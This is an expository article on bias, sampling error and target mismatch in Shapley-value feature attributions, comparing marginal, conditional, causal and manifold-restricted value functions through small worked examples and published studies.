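# Bias in sampling-based feature attribution, and when the explanation answers a different question

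## What a feature attribution estimates and where sampling error enters

A feature attribution is a list of numbers that divides the credit for one prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's input features. The model is f, and its input x is a row of d feature values, such as a passenger's sex, age and ticket class. Each feature receives one number, which is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) opens with a classifier that gives one Titanic passenger a 67% chance of survival, against 32% for passengers in general. Being female accounts for the increase. Her third-class ticket lowers her chance, and being an adult lowers it slightly.

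Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use feature attributions to justify decisions, and most attribution methods work from random samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports two explanations of one refused loan, both produced with SHAP, a widely used family of attribution methods, from the same model and application. One run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. The other ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest, so the top-three lists had no feature in common. Anyone who sees both lists will at least suspect a problem. But two runs can also agree exactly and both be wrong, because the sampling rule is biased in the same direction every time or because it converges on a different quantity from the one the reader had in mind.

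### Coalitions and the Shapley value

The theory behind SHAP comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players might divide what they earn together. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the example of a company whose daily profit v(S) depends on the set S of employees who come to work that day. The problem is to decide how much each employee should earn.

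For a model, the features take the place of the employees. A *coalition* S is the subset of features that count as present, and the rest count as absent. The *value function* v(S) assigns an output to every coalition. Present features keep their values from x. Most models cannot run on a row with missing values, and f does not determine how to fill in the absent features, so whoever sets up the calculation has to choose. They can use values from other rows of data without regard to the present features (the marginal value function), or values that plausibly go with the present features (the conditional value function).

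Adding feature i to a coalition changes the value by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the feature's marginal contribution. That difference usually depends on which features are already there. The *Shapley value* averages it over all orders in which the features could be added:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{O}\Big[v(\mathrm{Pre}_i(O)\cup\{i\}) - v(\mathrm{Pre}_i(O))\Big]$$

Here O runs over the d! orders of the feature set D, and Pre_i(O) is the set of features that come before i in that order. Many orders put the same set S in front of i, exactly |S|!(d − |S| − 1)! of them, and collecting these gives the subset formula:

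$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\Big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big]$$

An AND rule on two features has v = 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. In the order (1, 2), feature 1 arrives first and changes nothing. In the order (2, 1), it arrives last and raises the value from 0 to 1. Its average contribution is 1/2. The subset formula gives the same result, with a weight of 1/2 on the empty coalition (contribution 0) and 1/2 on the coalition {2} (contribution 1). Feature 2 also gets 1/2, by symmetry. The shares sum to v(D) − v(∅), which is 1 here. The shares sum to this difference in every game because the contributions along any single order telescope to it. This property is called efficiency, completeness or local accuracy.

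Removing one feature at a time would take less computation, but Štrumbelj and Kononenko give an example where it fails. Suppose a model computes the OR of two inputs, both equal to 1. Masking either input leaves the output at 1, so one-at-a-time removal gives both inputs zero credit for a result they produce. The Shapley value also considers the case where both inputs are unknown. If an unknown input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected output in that case is 3/4. The two inputs split the remaining 1/4, so each gets 1/8.

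Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in *A value for n-person games* (1953), deriving it from three axioms that determine it uniquely. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to the predictions of arbitrary classifiers and provided a sampling algorithm. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee introduced the name SHAP, showed that six existing attribution methods share one additive form, and proposed KernelSHAP, which estimates all the Shapley values together by regression.

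### Why sampling is necessary

Both formulas require the value of v at every coalition, and d features have 2^d coalitions. Ten features give 1,024, which is manageable, and twenty give about a million. The heart-arrhythmia data in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's experiments have 279 features, which give roughly 10^84 coalitions. Chen and colleagues list methods that avoid coalition sampling for linear models and trees. For models in general, *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) calls exact computation intractable.

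Computing v(S) usually takes more than one model call. When rows of background data supply the values for absent features, each coalition requires one call per row. Hwang and colleagues explained 9,000 credit records using 100 background rows and 1,024 coalitions per record. This required more than 900 million model evaluations and took about 24 hours on one NVIDIA L40S processor.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate the order formula by sampling. To estimate the share of feature i, their algorithm picks a random order of the features and a random comparison row y. It then builds two hybrid rows that take x's values for the features before i in the order and y's values for the features after it. The rows differ only in feature i, which has x's value in one and y's in the other. The algorithm runs the model on both rows, records the difference in output, repeats this m times and averages the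 differences. It never computes a full v(S). One comparison row per order is enough because averaging is linear, so the noise from the rows averages out along with the noise from the orders.

The average of m recorded differences has variance σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of one difference. For outputs between 0 and 1, σ² is at most 1. In that worst case, about 65,000 samples per feature keep 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the exact value, however many features the model has. For the actual models in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's table, the largest σ² is 0.44. On synthetic data, where they could compute the exact answer, about a thousand samples per feature gave a reasonably low error.

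### Bias, variance and consistency

The accuracy of an estimate is judged against a *target quantity* (statisticians say estimand), the exact number a procedure would return with unlimited samples. The *estimator* is the rule that turns a finite sample into an approximation of the target. If the estimator is run many times on fresh samples, its *bias* is the difference between its average result and the target, and its *variance* is the scatter of the results around their own average. A *consistent* estimator converges to the target as the sample grows, even if it is biased at finite sample sizes.

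The AND game shows how bias, variance and consistency differ. An estimator that draws one random order and reports feature 1's contribution returns 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Its average is the correct value, 1/2, so its bias is zero, and its variance is 1/4. Averaging m random orders cuts the variance to 1/(4m). Code that always adds the features in column order, 1 and then 2, reports 0 for feature 1 on every run. Its variance is zero, but its bias is −1/2 however many runs are averaged. Dividing the total from m random orders by m + 1 instead of m gives a biased but consistent estimator, whose bias of −1/(2(m + 1)) approaches zero as m grows.

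An identity ties the terms together. Writing φ for the exact attributions and φ̂ for the estimated ones,

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\phi-\phi\|^2 \;=\; \mathbb{E}\|\hat\phi-\mathbb{E}\hat\phi\|^2 \;+\; \|\mathbb{E}\hat\phi-\phi\|^2$$

or in words, mean squared error = variance + squared bias. (The cross term averages to zero.) By this measure the single random order and the fixed column order are equally bad in the AND game, at 1/4 each for feature 1, but extra samples help only the random one.

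Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, computed squared bias and variance from 250 runs on one census-income prediction and found that variance dominated the error. The average of R runs still has 1/R of the variance of a single run, which can be mistaken for squared bias. In Covert and Lee's plot, a provably unbiased estimator appears to have some bias. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) reports its errors in the same two terms over 100 replications, so the remaining variance there would be about 1% of the variance of a single run.

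### Four parts of the gap

Mean squared error measures the distance to the target quantity, which may not be what the user wanted. A fuller account needs two more terms. Let φ̂ be the reported number and φ_data the exact answer over all coalitions, given the rows and fitted models at hand. Let φ_pop be the exact answer with unlimited, correctly modelled data, and ψ the number that would answer the user's question. Then

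$$\hat\phi-\psi = (\hat\phi-\mathbb{E}\hat\phi)+(\mathbb{E}\hat\phi-\phi_{\text{data}})+(\phi_{\text{data}}-\phi_{\text{pop}})+(\phi_{\text{pop}}-\psi)$$

where the expectation runs over the random coalitions with the data held fixed. In the order of the equation, the parts are these:

| Part of the gap | Source | More coalitions | More or better-modelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling error | Luck of the draw | Shrinks; variance typically falls as 1/m | No help |
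| Estimator bias | The rule that turns samples into an estimate | Shrinks if the estimator is consistent | No help |
| Data error | Too few background rows, or a poor model of how features go together | No help | Shrinks |
| Target mismatch | A target that does not fit the question | No help | No help |

Rerunning an explanation reveals its random error but can miss other errors. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation for neural networks, returns the same answer each time for a given set of background rows, and Chen and colleagues class it as free of variance but not of bias. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) compares several attribution methods with a benchmark, then runs each attribution twice with 200 random orders and takes the mean absolute difference between the two runs as an estimate of sampling error. The paper's own method, DAG-SHAP, stayed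 closest to the benchmark after an adjustment for that error. This check suits random-order sampling because such sampling is unbiased. Two runs of a biased estimator would share the bias, so their difference would not show it.

Data error can go unnoticed in the same way. Background rows drawn at random give an unbiased estimate of the marginal value function, as Chen and colleagues point out, but any particular draw of 100 rows shifts the attributions, and every rerun on those rows repeats the shift. Drawing new rows for each run makes this error visible as variation between runs. Three of the data sets that Hwang and colleagues used have only eight or ten features, few enough for their KernelSHAP budget to cover every coalition. The attributions still changed when the background rows did, and sampling more coalitions could not have prevented it. More rows don't always help with the conditional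 value function either. If a method wrongly assumes that the features follow a bell-shaped joint distribution, correcting the error requires a different assumption.

AND also illustrates target mismatch when treated as a model, where f outputs 1 when both of its inputs are 1, and x = (1, 1). Filling absent inputs with 0 gives the game above, in which each feature gets 1/2. Filling them with fair coin flips instead gives v(∅) = 1/4, v({1}) = v({2}) = 1/2 and v({1, 2}) = 1, so each feature gets ½ · ¼ + ½ · ½ = 3/8. Both answers are exact, so a user who wanted one and received the other has an error of 1/8 that no amount of computation can reduce.

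Published methods make such switches too, sometimes within a single paper. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional expectations, then propose to compute them by assuming that the features are independent, which amounts to using the marginal value function. Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two value functions agree only if that independence holds. When features are correlated, a larger sample therefore generally brings the estimate closer to a different quantity from the one defined. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's estimator is unbiased, but its target treats every value of a feature as equally likely, and few real data sets come close to that.

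The mismatch can also come from the idea of credit itself. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that people use attribution methods to find out which features are responsible for an output, while the methods estimate local sensitivity, or a contribution relative to a baseline the analyst picked. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) goes further and advises against Shapley-based explanations outside narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Someone who wants exactly the average contribution against a stated baseline has no mismatch and needs to consider only the other parts of the gap.

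### What each family of methods samples

The same accounting works outside the Shapley family, but the methods sample different things. Shapley methods sample coalitions, or orders of features, together with background rows. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes how LIME samples perturbed copies of the input and fits a simple model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to x. The perturbations depend on the type of data. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) describes replacing values in tables, masking words or word pieces in text, and changing superpixels (patches of neighbouring pixels) in images. Gradient methods sample the points at which to take derivatives. Integrated Gradients uses points along a straight line from a baseline input to x, often on a fixed grid, which makes the error numerical rather than random. Other gradient methods average over noisy copies of x.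 A language model can produce different text each time it is given the same prompt. An attribution method then has to sample outputs for each version of the prompt, which adds noise in v(S) to the noise from choosing S.

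## Choosing the question: what it means for a feature to be absent

The meaning of a Shapley value depends on what v(S) stands for when some features are absent. Someone who asks why a model gave an output is usually asking one of three questions. How much does the model's formula use this feature? How much does knowing the feature help us predict the output? How would the output change if someone changed the feature in the world? The three answers are the same if the features are independent and have no causal influence on each other, but they usually differ if the features are correlated. A chart labelled "SHAP values" could show any of them.

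### Four value functions on one small model

The differences appear even in f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, a model with two binary inputs that ignores the second. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) places this model in two settings. In a court, x₁ records whether a convict is a repeat offender, x₂ records race, and the output is a prediction of future offending. In a hospital, x₁ records whether a patient has a high heart rate, x₂ records whether the patient is obese, and the output is the predicted risk of a heart attack.

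Suppose each feature equals 1 for half the people, and 90% of people with x₂ = 1 also have x₁ = 1. Then (1, 1) and (0, 0) each make up 45% of the data, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) each make up 5%. The row to explain is x = (1, 1), where the output is 1.

The *marginal value function* draws the absent features, written X_S̄, without regard to the present ones:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]$$

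With no feature present, the value is the average output, 0.5. With feature 1 present, it is 1. With only feature 2 present, the absent X₁ still equals 1 with probability 0.5, so the value stays at 0.5. Adding feature 2 never changes the value, so the attributions are 0.5 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2.

The *conditional value function* averages over the rows that agree with x on the present features:

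$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

Now v({2}) is 0.9, because 90% of the people with x₂ = 1 have x₁ = 1. The attributions become

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.9)=0.3,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.9-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.2$$

Feature 2 gets a credit of 0.2, although f does not depend on it, because anyone who learns that x₂ = 1 can raise their guess of the output from 0.5 to 0.9.

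The *single-baseline value function* takes the absent features from one fixed comparison row x′:

$$v_{\text{base}}(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$$

With the baseline (0, 0), the attributions are 1 and 0. With (1, 0), both are 0 because the output is 1 for both the baseline and the row being explained. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call this version Baseline Shapley in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, and show that averaging its attributions over baselines drawn at random from the data gives the marginal attribution. Here, half of the baselines have x₁′ = 0 and give feature 1 an attribution of 1. The other half give it 0, so the average is 0.5.

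The *causal value function*, which Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Causal Shapley Values*, is

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]$$

The do(·) notation, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means setting features from outside and overriding whatever normally determines them. This affects the remaining features only if the ones that were set are among their causes. If feature 2 causes feature 1, setting x₂ to 1 makes x₁ equal 1 in 90% of cases, so v({2}) = 0.9 and the attributions are 0.3 and 0.2. If feature 1 causes feature 2, setting x₂ does not affect x₁, so v({2}) = 0.5 and the attributions are 0.5 and 0. The attributions are also 0.5 and 0 if the two features instead share a hidden common cause.

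| Value function | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Single baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Causal, feature 2 causes feature 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Causal, feature 1 causes feature 2, or a third factor causes both | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

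The marginal and conditional versions differ only in v({2}), the coalition that contains x₂ but not x₁, which the model needs. The causal structures behind the causal rows can all reproduce the 45/5/5/45 split exactly, so a larger sample of these two columns could not show which is correct. *Causal SHAP* (2025) learns the causal graph from the data with a discovery algorithm, which can sometimes determine the direction of causation when there are more features. But Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, point out that observations alone do not in general determine causal structure.

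### Credit for an unused feature

The 0.2 for feature 2 is not a mistake under the premise that Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) adopt in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They think v(S) should be as close as possible to f(x) for someone who knows only the features in S. Under squared error, the best such guess is the conditional expectation. KernelSHAP uses marginal draws instead, and Aas and colleagues warn that the resulting explanations can be badly wrong when features are dependent, even if the model is linear. They judge those explanations against the conditional Shapley value, so their argument depends on the premise.

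Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reject the premise. They use the same f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ with two features that are always equal. The conditional version then gives each feature 0.25, even though x₁ determines the output and x₂ has no effect on it. More generally, if p is the probability that X₁ = 1 given X₂ = 1, the unused feature gets (p − ½)/2, a share that depends entirely on the data. Janzing and colleagues concluded that Lundberg and Lee had the theory wrong and the software right, and they wrote partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation.

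Sundararajan and Najmi turn the complaint into an axiom they call Dummy, which says that a feature's attribution must be zero if changing the feature never changes f. They fitted a sparse linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten available features, but the conditional version gave non-zero credit to the other seven. They worry particularly about fairness audits, where an auditor who requires a model to ignore some feature could see that the feature received credit and wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

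Shapley's uniqueness theorem does not settle the matter, because its condition that a player who contributes nothing receives nothing applies to v, while Dummy applies to f. Under the conditional value function, feature 2 does contribute, because it raises v from 0.5 to 0.9 when it arrives first. All the versions in the table satisfy Shapley's axioms for their own v, so Sundararajan and Najmi regard the uniqueness result as meaningless for choosing between them. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, opposes the conditional version on other grounds but agrees that it breaks no axiom.

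Giving credit to a feature the model does not use may also be useful. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model of five-year mortality on US health-survey data from 25,535 people and left body mass index out of the inputs. The conditional version still gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with features the model does use. They suggest using this credit to detect a model that relies on a sensitive attribute through proxies after its developers have removed the attribute itself.

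Both attributions for race in the court example are correct. The marginal attribution is 0 because the formula does not use race, and the conditional attribution is 0.2 because race carries information about the predictions. A defendant who asks whether the court's software reads the race field needs the marginal attribution, but it would mislead someone studying whether predictions differ by race.

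Michiels and colleagues try to report both facts together. They split each conditional contribution into an interventional part and a dependence part. The interventional part is the effect of setting the feature while the distribution of the remaining absent features stays the same. The dependence part is the effect of the change in that distribution once the feature's value is known. In the example, feature 1's 0.3 is entirely interventional and feature 2's 0.2 is entirely dependence. The split shows why feature 2 gets credit, but it does not recover the marginal answer. Feature 1 still gets 0.3 instead of 0.5 because the calculation conditions on the features that came earlier in the order.

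### Editing an input is not changing the world

Janzing and colleagues also give a causal argument for the marginal version, and their argument has caused much confusion about the word "interventional". They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, and that a real feature, such as a patient's weight, is separate from the number entered into the program. The two normally match, but someone can enter a different number. Doing so leaves the other entries unchanged, however weight and heart rate may be connected in the body. The average output after setting the inputs in S is therefore taken over the ordinary joint distribution of the other inputs, which makes it the marginal value function. The derivation requires no knowledge of how the real features affect each other.

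In the hospital example, intervening on the input means changing the obesity field from 1 to 0 and running the model again. The output stays the same, as the marginal attribution of 0 indicates. If a patient loses weight, their heart rate may also fall, which would change x₁ and therefore the prediction. The marginal attribution doesn't measure that effect. The term "interventional" is correct for a change to the input field, but readers can easily mistake it for a claim about the patient.

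Explaining the prediction is also different from explaining the patient's actual risk, because a model can respond strongly to a feature that has no effect on heart attacks. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* distinguishes causal Shapley values, which use the average of f(X) after an intervention, from do-Shapley values, which use the average of the real outcome Y.

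Heskes and colleagues accept the derivation as an account of the algorithm, but object that people who ask for an explanation usually care about the world. By construction, marginal values contain only direct effects, so a root cause such as a genetic marker gets no credit if it acts only through other features. One of their examples is a model of bicycle rentals that uses temperature but not season. On two days at 13 °C, one in autumn and one in winter, the marginal explanations are identical, although 13 °C is cool for the autumn day and warm for the winter one. The causal version credits season for its influence on temperature and separates direct from indirect effects. In the two-feature example, if feature 2 causes feature 1, feature 2's 0.2 is purely indirect and feature 1's 0.3 is purely direct.

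Janzing and colleagues had already limited their claim to the input-output system, explicitly excluding causal relations outside the computer. So the two groups disagree about what to explain, but hardly at all about the mathematics. The causal version requires more assumptions, including a causal graph. Even with a correct graph, one must still choose between the symmetric version and an asymmetric one, also considered by Heskes and colleagues, in which causes always enter the coalition before their effects. If feature 2 causes feature 1, only the order (2, 1) counts in the asymmetric version, and the attributions are 0.1 and 0.4 instead of 0.3 and 0.2. Heskes and colleagues say the choice depends on the context, and that the asymmetric version suits people who want to trace an outcome back to its root cause.

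Michiels and colleagues recommend the conditional version for the hospital because losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate. That reasoning is causal, and the conditional attribution supports it only if obesity raises heart rate. If a third factor causes both obesity and a high heart rate, the conditional attribution for obesity is still 0.2, but the causal attribution is 0. Michiels and colleagues grant that causal relations are more intuitive, but fall back on the conditional version because people often lack the causal knowledge. Lacking a causal graph is a real obstacle, but a correlation still doesn't estimate what weight loss would do.

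Rozenfeld shows that, for two features, the conditional attributions equal the average of the asymmetric causal attributions for the two possible directions. In the example, the causal attributions are (0.5, 0) if feature 1 causes feature 2 and (0.1, 0.4) if feature 2 causes feature 1. Their average is (0.3, 0.2), which matches the conditional attributions. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional version treats correlation as causation in both directions at once, and that nobody should use it when features are correlated. This conclusion relies on his premise that explanation is always about causes. Someone who only wants to know how much x₂ helps predict the output can use the conditional version without assuming any causal direction.

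Martin and Haufe show how easily people mistake one interpretation for the other. In their simulated example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood-glucose test for diabetes. Glucose rises by 0.4 units per gram of carbohydrate eaten and by 40 units if the patient has diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. The Shapley values nevertheless associate a large breakfast with a lower probability of diabetes, because a large breakfast could also explain a high glucose reading. Someone who interpreted this association causally would conclude that carbohydrates protect against diabetes.

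Martin and Haufe use conditional expectations of Y to explain the outcome itself, not a fixed model. An accurate model would show the same pattern, however, and switching to the marginal version would not remove it, because the model's formula has to lower the risk estimate when the breakfast was large. Their remedy is to treat the context features as set by intervention, which brings the attribution for breakfast to zero but again requires the causal graph.

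### Rows that could not exist

The main objection to the marginal version is that, when features are correlated, many of the rows it feeds to the model are rare or impossible. This happens because it combines x's values for the present features with other people's values for the absent ones. Rozenfeld, who defends the marginal version, gives the example of a person under 16 with a driver's licence. Researchers call the region where real data lie the *data manifold*, and describe combinations outside it as off-manifold. In the two-feature example, when only feature 2 is present, half of the combined rows are (0, 1), which makes up 5% of the data. If the two features were always equal, (0, 1) would never occur in the data.

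Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that a model is not trained off the data manifold and may behave wildly there. They add that models nobody could tell apart in use can still differ off the manifold. Suppose the two features are always equal, and compare f = x₁ with g = x₂. The models agree on every row that can occur, but the marginal attributions are (0.5, 0) for f and (0, 0.5) for g. The conditional attributions are (0.25, 0.25) for both. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves a stronger result for data on the diagonal of a square, showing that one can produce any desired marginal SHAP values by changing a model only away from the data.

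Frye and colleagues show that marginal attributions can hide a link between a feature and a model's predictions. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The fine-tuned model made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data. Its marginal attribution for sex, averaged over the data set, was zero, but the conditional attributions were similar for both models.

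That zero is correct for the formula, since the penalty had removed the direct dependence, but it would be poor evidence that the model treats men and women alike. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses marginal attributions to test for discrimination, and much less of one for someone who wants to know which fields the model uses directly.

Their experiment on outliers is harder to answer this way. They generated 10,000 rows of 20 features. In normal rows, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden bit. In the 1% of rows that were outliers, the first five features followed the opposite bit. A standard outlier detector classified every row correctly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if it gave the five largest shares to the first five features. The marginal explanations failed for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two-thirds at the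 highest. The conditional explanations failed far less often.

Frye and colleagues sampled from the known distributions, so the result cannot be due to a poor model of how the features go together. It came from splicing together features from rows with different hidden bits. This breaks the correlations, so the detector received outliers even among combinations of normal values. A user would ask what is unusual about a given row, and the marginal values often pointed to the wrong features, though they arguably still give a faithful description of a detector that reacts to any broken correlation.

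Rozenfeld replies that impossible rows are a practical problem, caused by sparse data and poor extrapolation, which analysts can often reduce, whereas the conditional version is flawed in principle. His argument has some merit. When two features are perfectly correlated, the only way to find out whether a model computes x₁ or x₂ is to run it on a row where they differ, so anyone who wants to know what the formula uses has to accept off-manifold rows. But the model's outputs on those rows don't necessarily deserve equal weight in an explanation of its normal behaviour.

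Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise, ManifoldShap. Two of them had also written the 2019 defence of the marginal version with Janzing. ManifoldShap keeps the intervention but discards rows outside a chosen region Z of realistic inputs:

$$v_{\text{man}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in Z\big]$$

Taufiq and colleagues tested ManifoldShap on two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a true function that uses only the first, using each version to explain 500 points. The marginal version always ranked feature 1 higher, as it must. ManifoldShap ranked feature 2 higher for 4% of the points, and the conditional version did so for more than 30%. They then changed the model only outside the region that holds 99.9% of the data. After this change, the marginal version ranked feature 2 higher for more than half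 the points, and ManifoldShap did so for about 10%. These percentages count every point where feature 2 ranks higher as an error, so they measure how well each version answers the question about the formula. They are not evidence that the conditional version fails to answer the question about information.

The compromise also brings back some credit for unused features. In the two-feature example, let Z contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), which hold 90% of the data. Setting x₂ = 1 and staying inside Z forces x₁ to be 1, so v({2}) = 1 and both features get 0.25. That is more credit for the ignored feature than the conditional version gives it. Adding the two rare rows to Z returns the attributions to 0.5 and 0. Taufiq and colleagues describe the size of the region as a trade-off between robustness and causal accuracy. In practice a classifier usually draws the boundary, and *RelShap* (2026) notes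 that the explanations may then depend on the classifier's quality.

### Matching the value function to the question

In 2020, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* treated the existence of rival versions as a reason to distrust the whole approach. Chen, Janizek and colleagues replied that the marginal version is useful for attributions meant to be true to the model, and the conditional version for those meant to be true to the data. They supported this with two experiments.

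For the first they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults on the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, reset them to the average one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The marginal ranking produced a much larger drop. It was bound to do well. In a linear model with coefficients βᵢ and feature means μᵢ, the marginal Shapley value is

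$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$$

and resetting feature i to its mean changes the output by exactly this amount. The experiment illustrates that editing inputs is the marginal version's question. It does not show that applicants could make those changes in real life.

For their second experiment, Chen, Janizek and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking, because it shared credit with correlated genes that the model had left out. This suits a biologist who is choosing genes for further tests and isn't interested in the particular model. Marginal values can also share the credit if the model itself does, as it did when the researchers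 used an Elastic Net, a linear method that spreads its coefficients over correlated features.

Conditional values are called "true to the data", but they still depend on the model because they average f. Michiels and colleagues make this point and describe them as true to both the model and the data. Frye and colleagues show that if f equals the true probability of the label y, then v(S) becomes P(y | x_S), and the attributions describe the data alone. If a model has missed a relationship in the data, its attributions will not show that relationship under any value function.

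Six years later, usage is still divided. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used software, such as TreeSHAP (SHAP for tree models), default to the marginal value function. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, and estimates the conditional distributions with large pretrained models for tabular data. Users who do not check the settings can easily get a different version from the one they read about.

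Ease of reading doesn't identify the right version either. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated as clearest a variant that draws every absent feature separately, which also breaks the correlations among the absent features and produces even more impossible rows than the ordinary marginal version. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue that the provider of an explanation should state which conclusions it supports, because recipients cannot be expected to know. For a Shapley explanation, that statement has to begin by specifying the value function.

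The table below gives the attributions for the two-feature example, with x = (1, 1). The marginal and conditional versions agree when the features are independent. For f = x₁, they also agree whenever learning x₂ leaves the average of X₁ unchanged, even if it changes the spread.

| Question | Value function | Assumption needed | φ₁, φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the formula use this feature, compared with typical inputs? | Marginal | The model's outputs on combined rows are meaningful, including rows that could not occur | 0.5, 0 |
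| How much does the formula use it, compared with one particular case? | Single-baseline | The baseline is the comparison the user wants, and outputs on combined rows are meaningful | 1, 0 against (0, 0) |
| How much does the formula use it within the range of realistic inputs? | Manifold-restricted | The boundary of the realistic region is right | 0.5, 0 with all four rows; 0.25, 0.25 with only (0, 0) and (1, 1) |
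| How much does knowing this feature tell us about the prediction? | Conditional | The estimated conditional distributions are right | 0.3, 0.2 |
| How would the prediction change if someone changed the feature in the world? | Causal | The causal graph is right, and the data suffice to compute the effect of the change | 0.3, 0.2 if feature 2 causes feature 1; 0.5, 0 if feature 1 causes feature 2 |
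| Any of the questions about formula, information or change, with typical inputs as the comparison | Marginal, conditional and causal agree | The features are independent and do not cause each other | 0.5, 0 if P(X₁ = 1 given X₂ = 1) were 0.5 |

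## Choosing the data that stand in for absent features

A value function specifies where the values of absent features should come from, but the analyst still has to supply the data. The marginal version requires choosing a set of background rows. The conditional version requires estimating, from limited data, the distribution of the absent features given the values of the present ones. A poor choice of rows or a poor estimate shifts the attributions.

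### The comparison group is part of the question

Suppose a linear model scores loan applications and adds 2 points for every year an applicant has spent in their current job. The marginal attribution for this feature is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the comparison group's mean. For an applicant with 5 years in the job, that is 2 × (5 − 4) = +2 points compared with all applicants, who average 4 years, and 2 × (5 − 7) = −4 points compared with approved applicants, who average 7. Both attributions are correct because they compare the applicant with different groups.

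Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, treat every attribution as a contrast of this kind. They draw on psychological research holding that people explain a surprising outcome by comparing it with a normal one, and conclude that the user should choose the background deliberately. For example, if grading software gives a student's work a B+, a suitable background is the work that received an A−, the next grade up, rather than the whole class's work.

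Their argument relies on the same averaging result that Sundararajan and Najmi found for single baselines. A marginal attribution is an average of one-to-one comparisons with background rows, so changing the background changes how much weight each comparison gets.

Merrick and Taly compared two choices of reference data on a five-feature model of loan defaults, trained on LendingClub data. They explained the refusal of a high-income borrower whose predicted risk was 0.28. When the borrower was compared with all applications, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received 0.00, and the number of recently opened accounts received 0.10. When the comparison was with accepted applications only, credit score and income each received 0.02, the debt ratio 0.03 and recent accounts 0.11. The changes are too large to be sampling noise, because the 95% confidence intervals were no wider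 than ±0.0007. Recent accounts ranked first in both cases, but a borrower who saw only the comparison with all applications would conclude that credit score, income and debt ratio had played no part.

The choice of background data can also produce different attributions for features that the model treats identically. In another of their examples, a model recommends hiring a mover only if the applicant is male and a good lifter. In their data, 90% of applicants are men, 50% are good lifters, and every good lifter is a man. For a man who lifts well, the marginal attributions are 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting. The rule needs both conditions equally, but being male gets less credit because most of the background rows are also male. If the background were a single woman who is not a good lifter, each feature would get 0.5. The 0.05 could badly mislead anyone auditing the model for sex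 discrimination.

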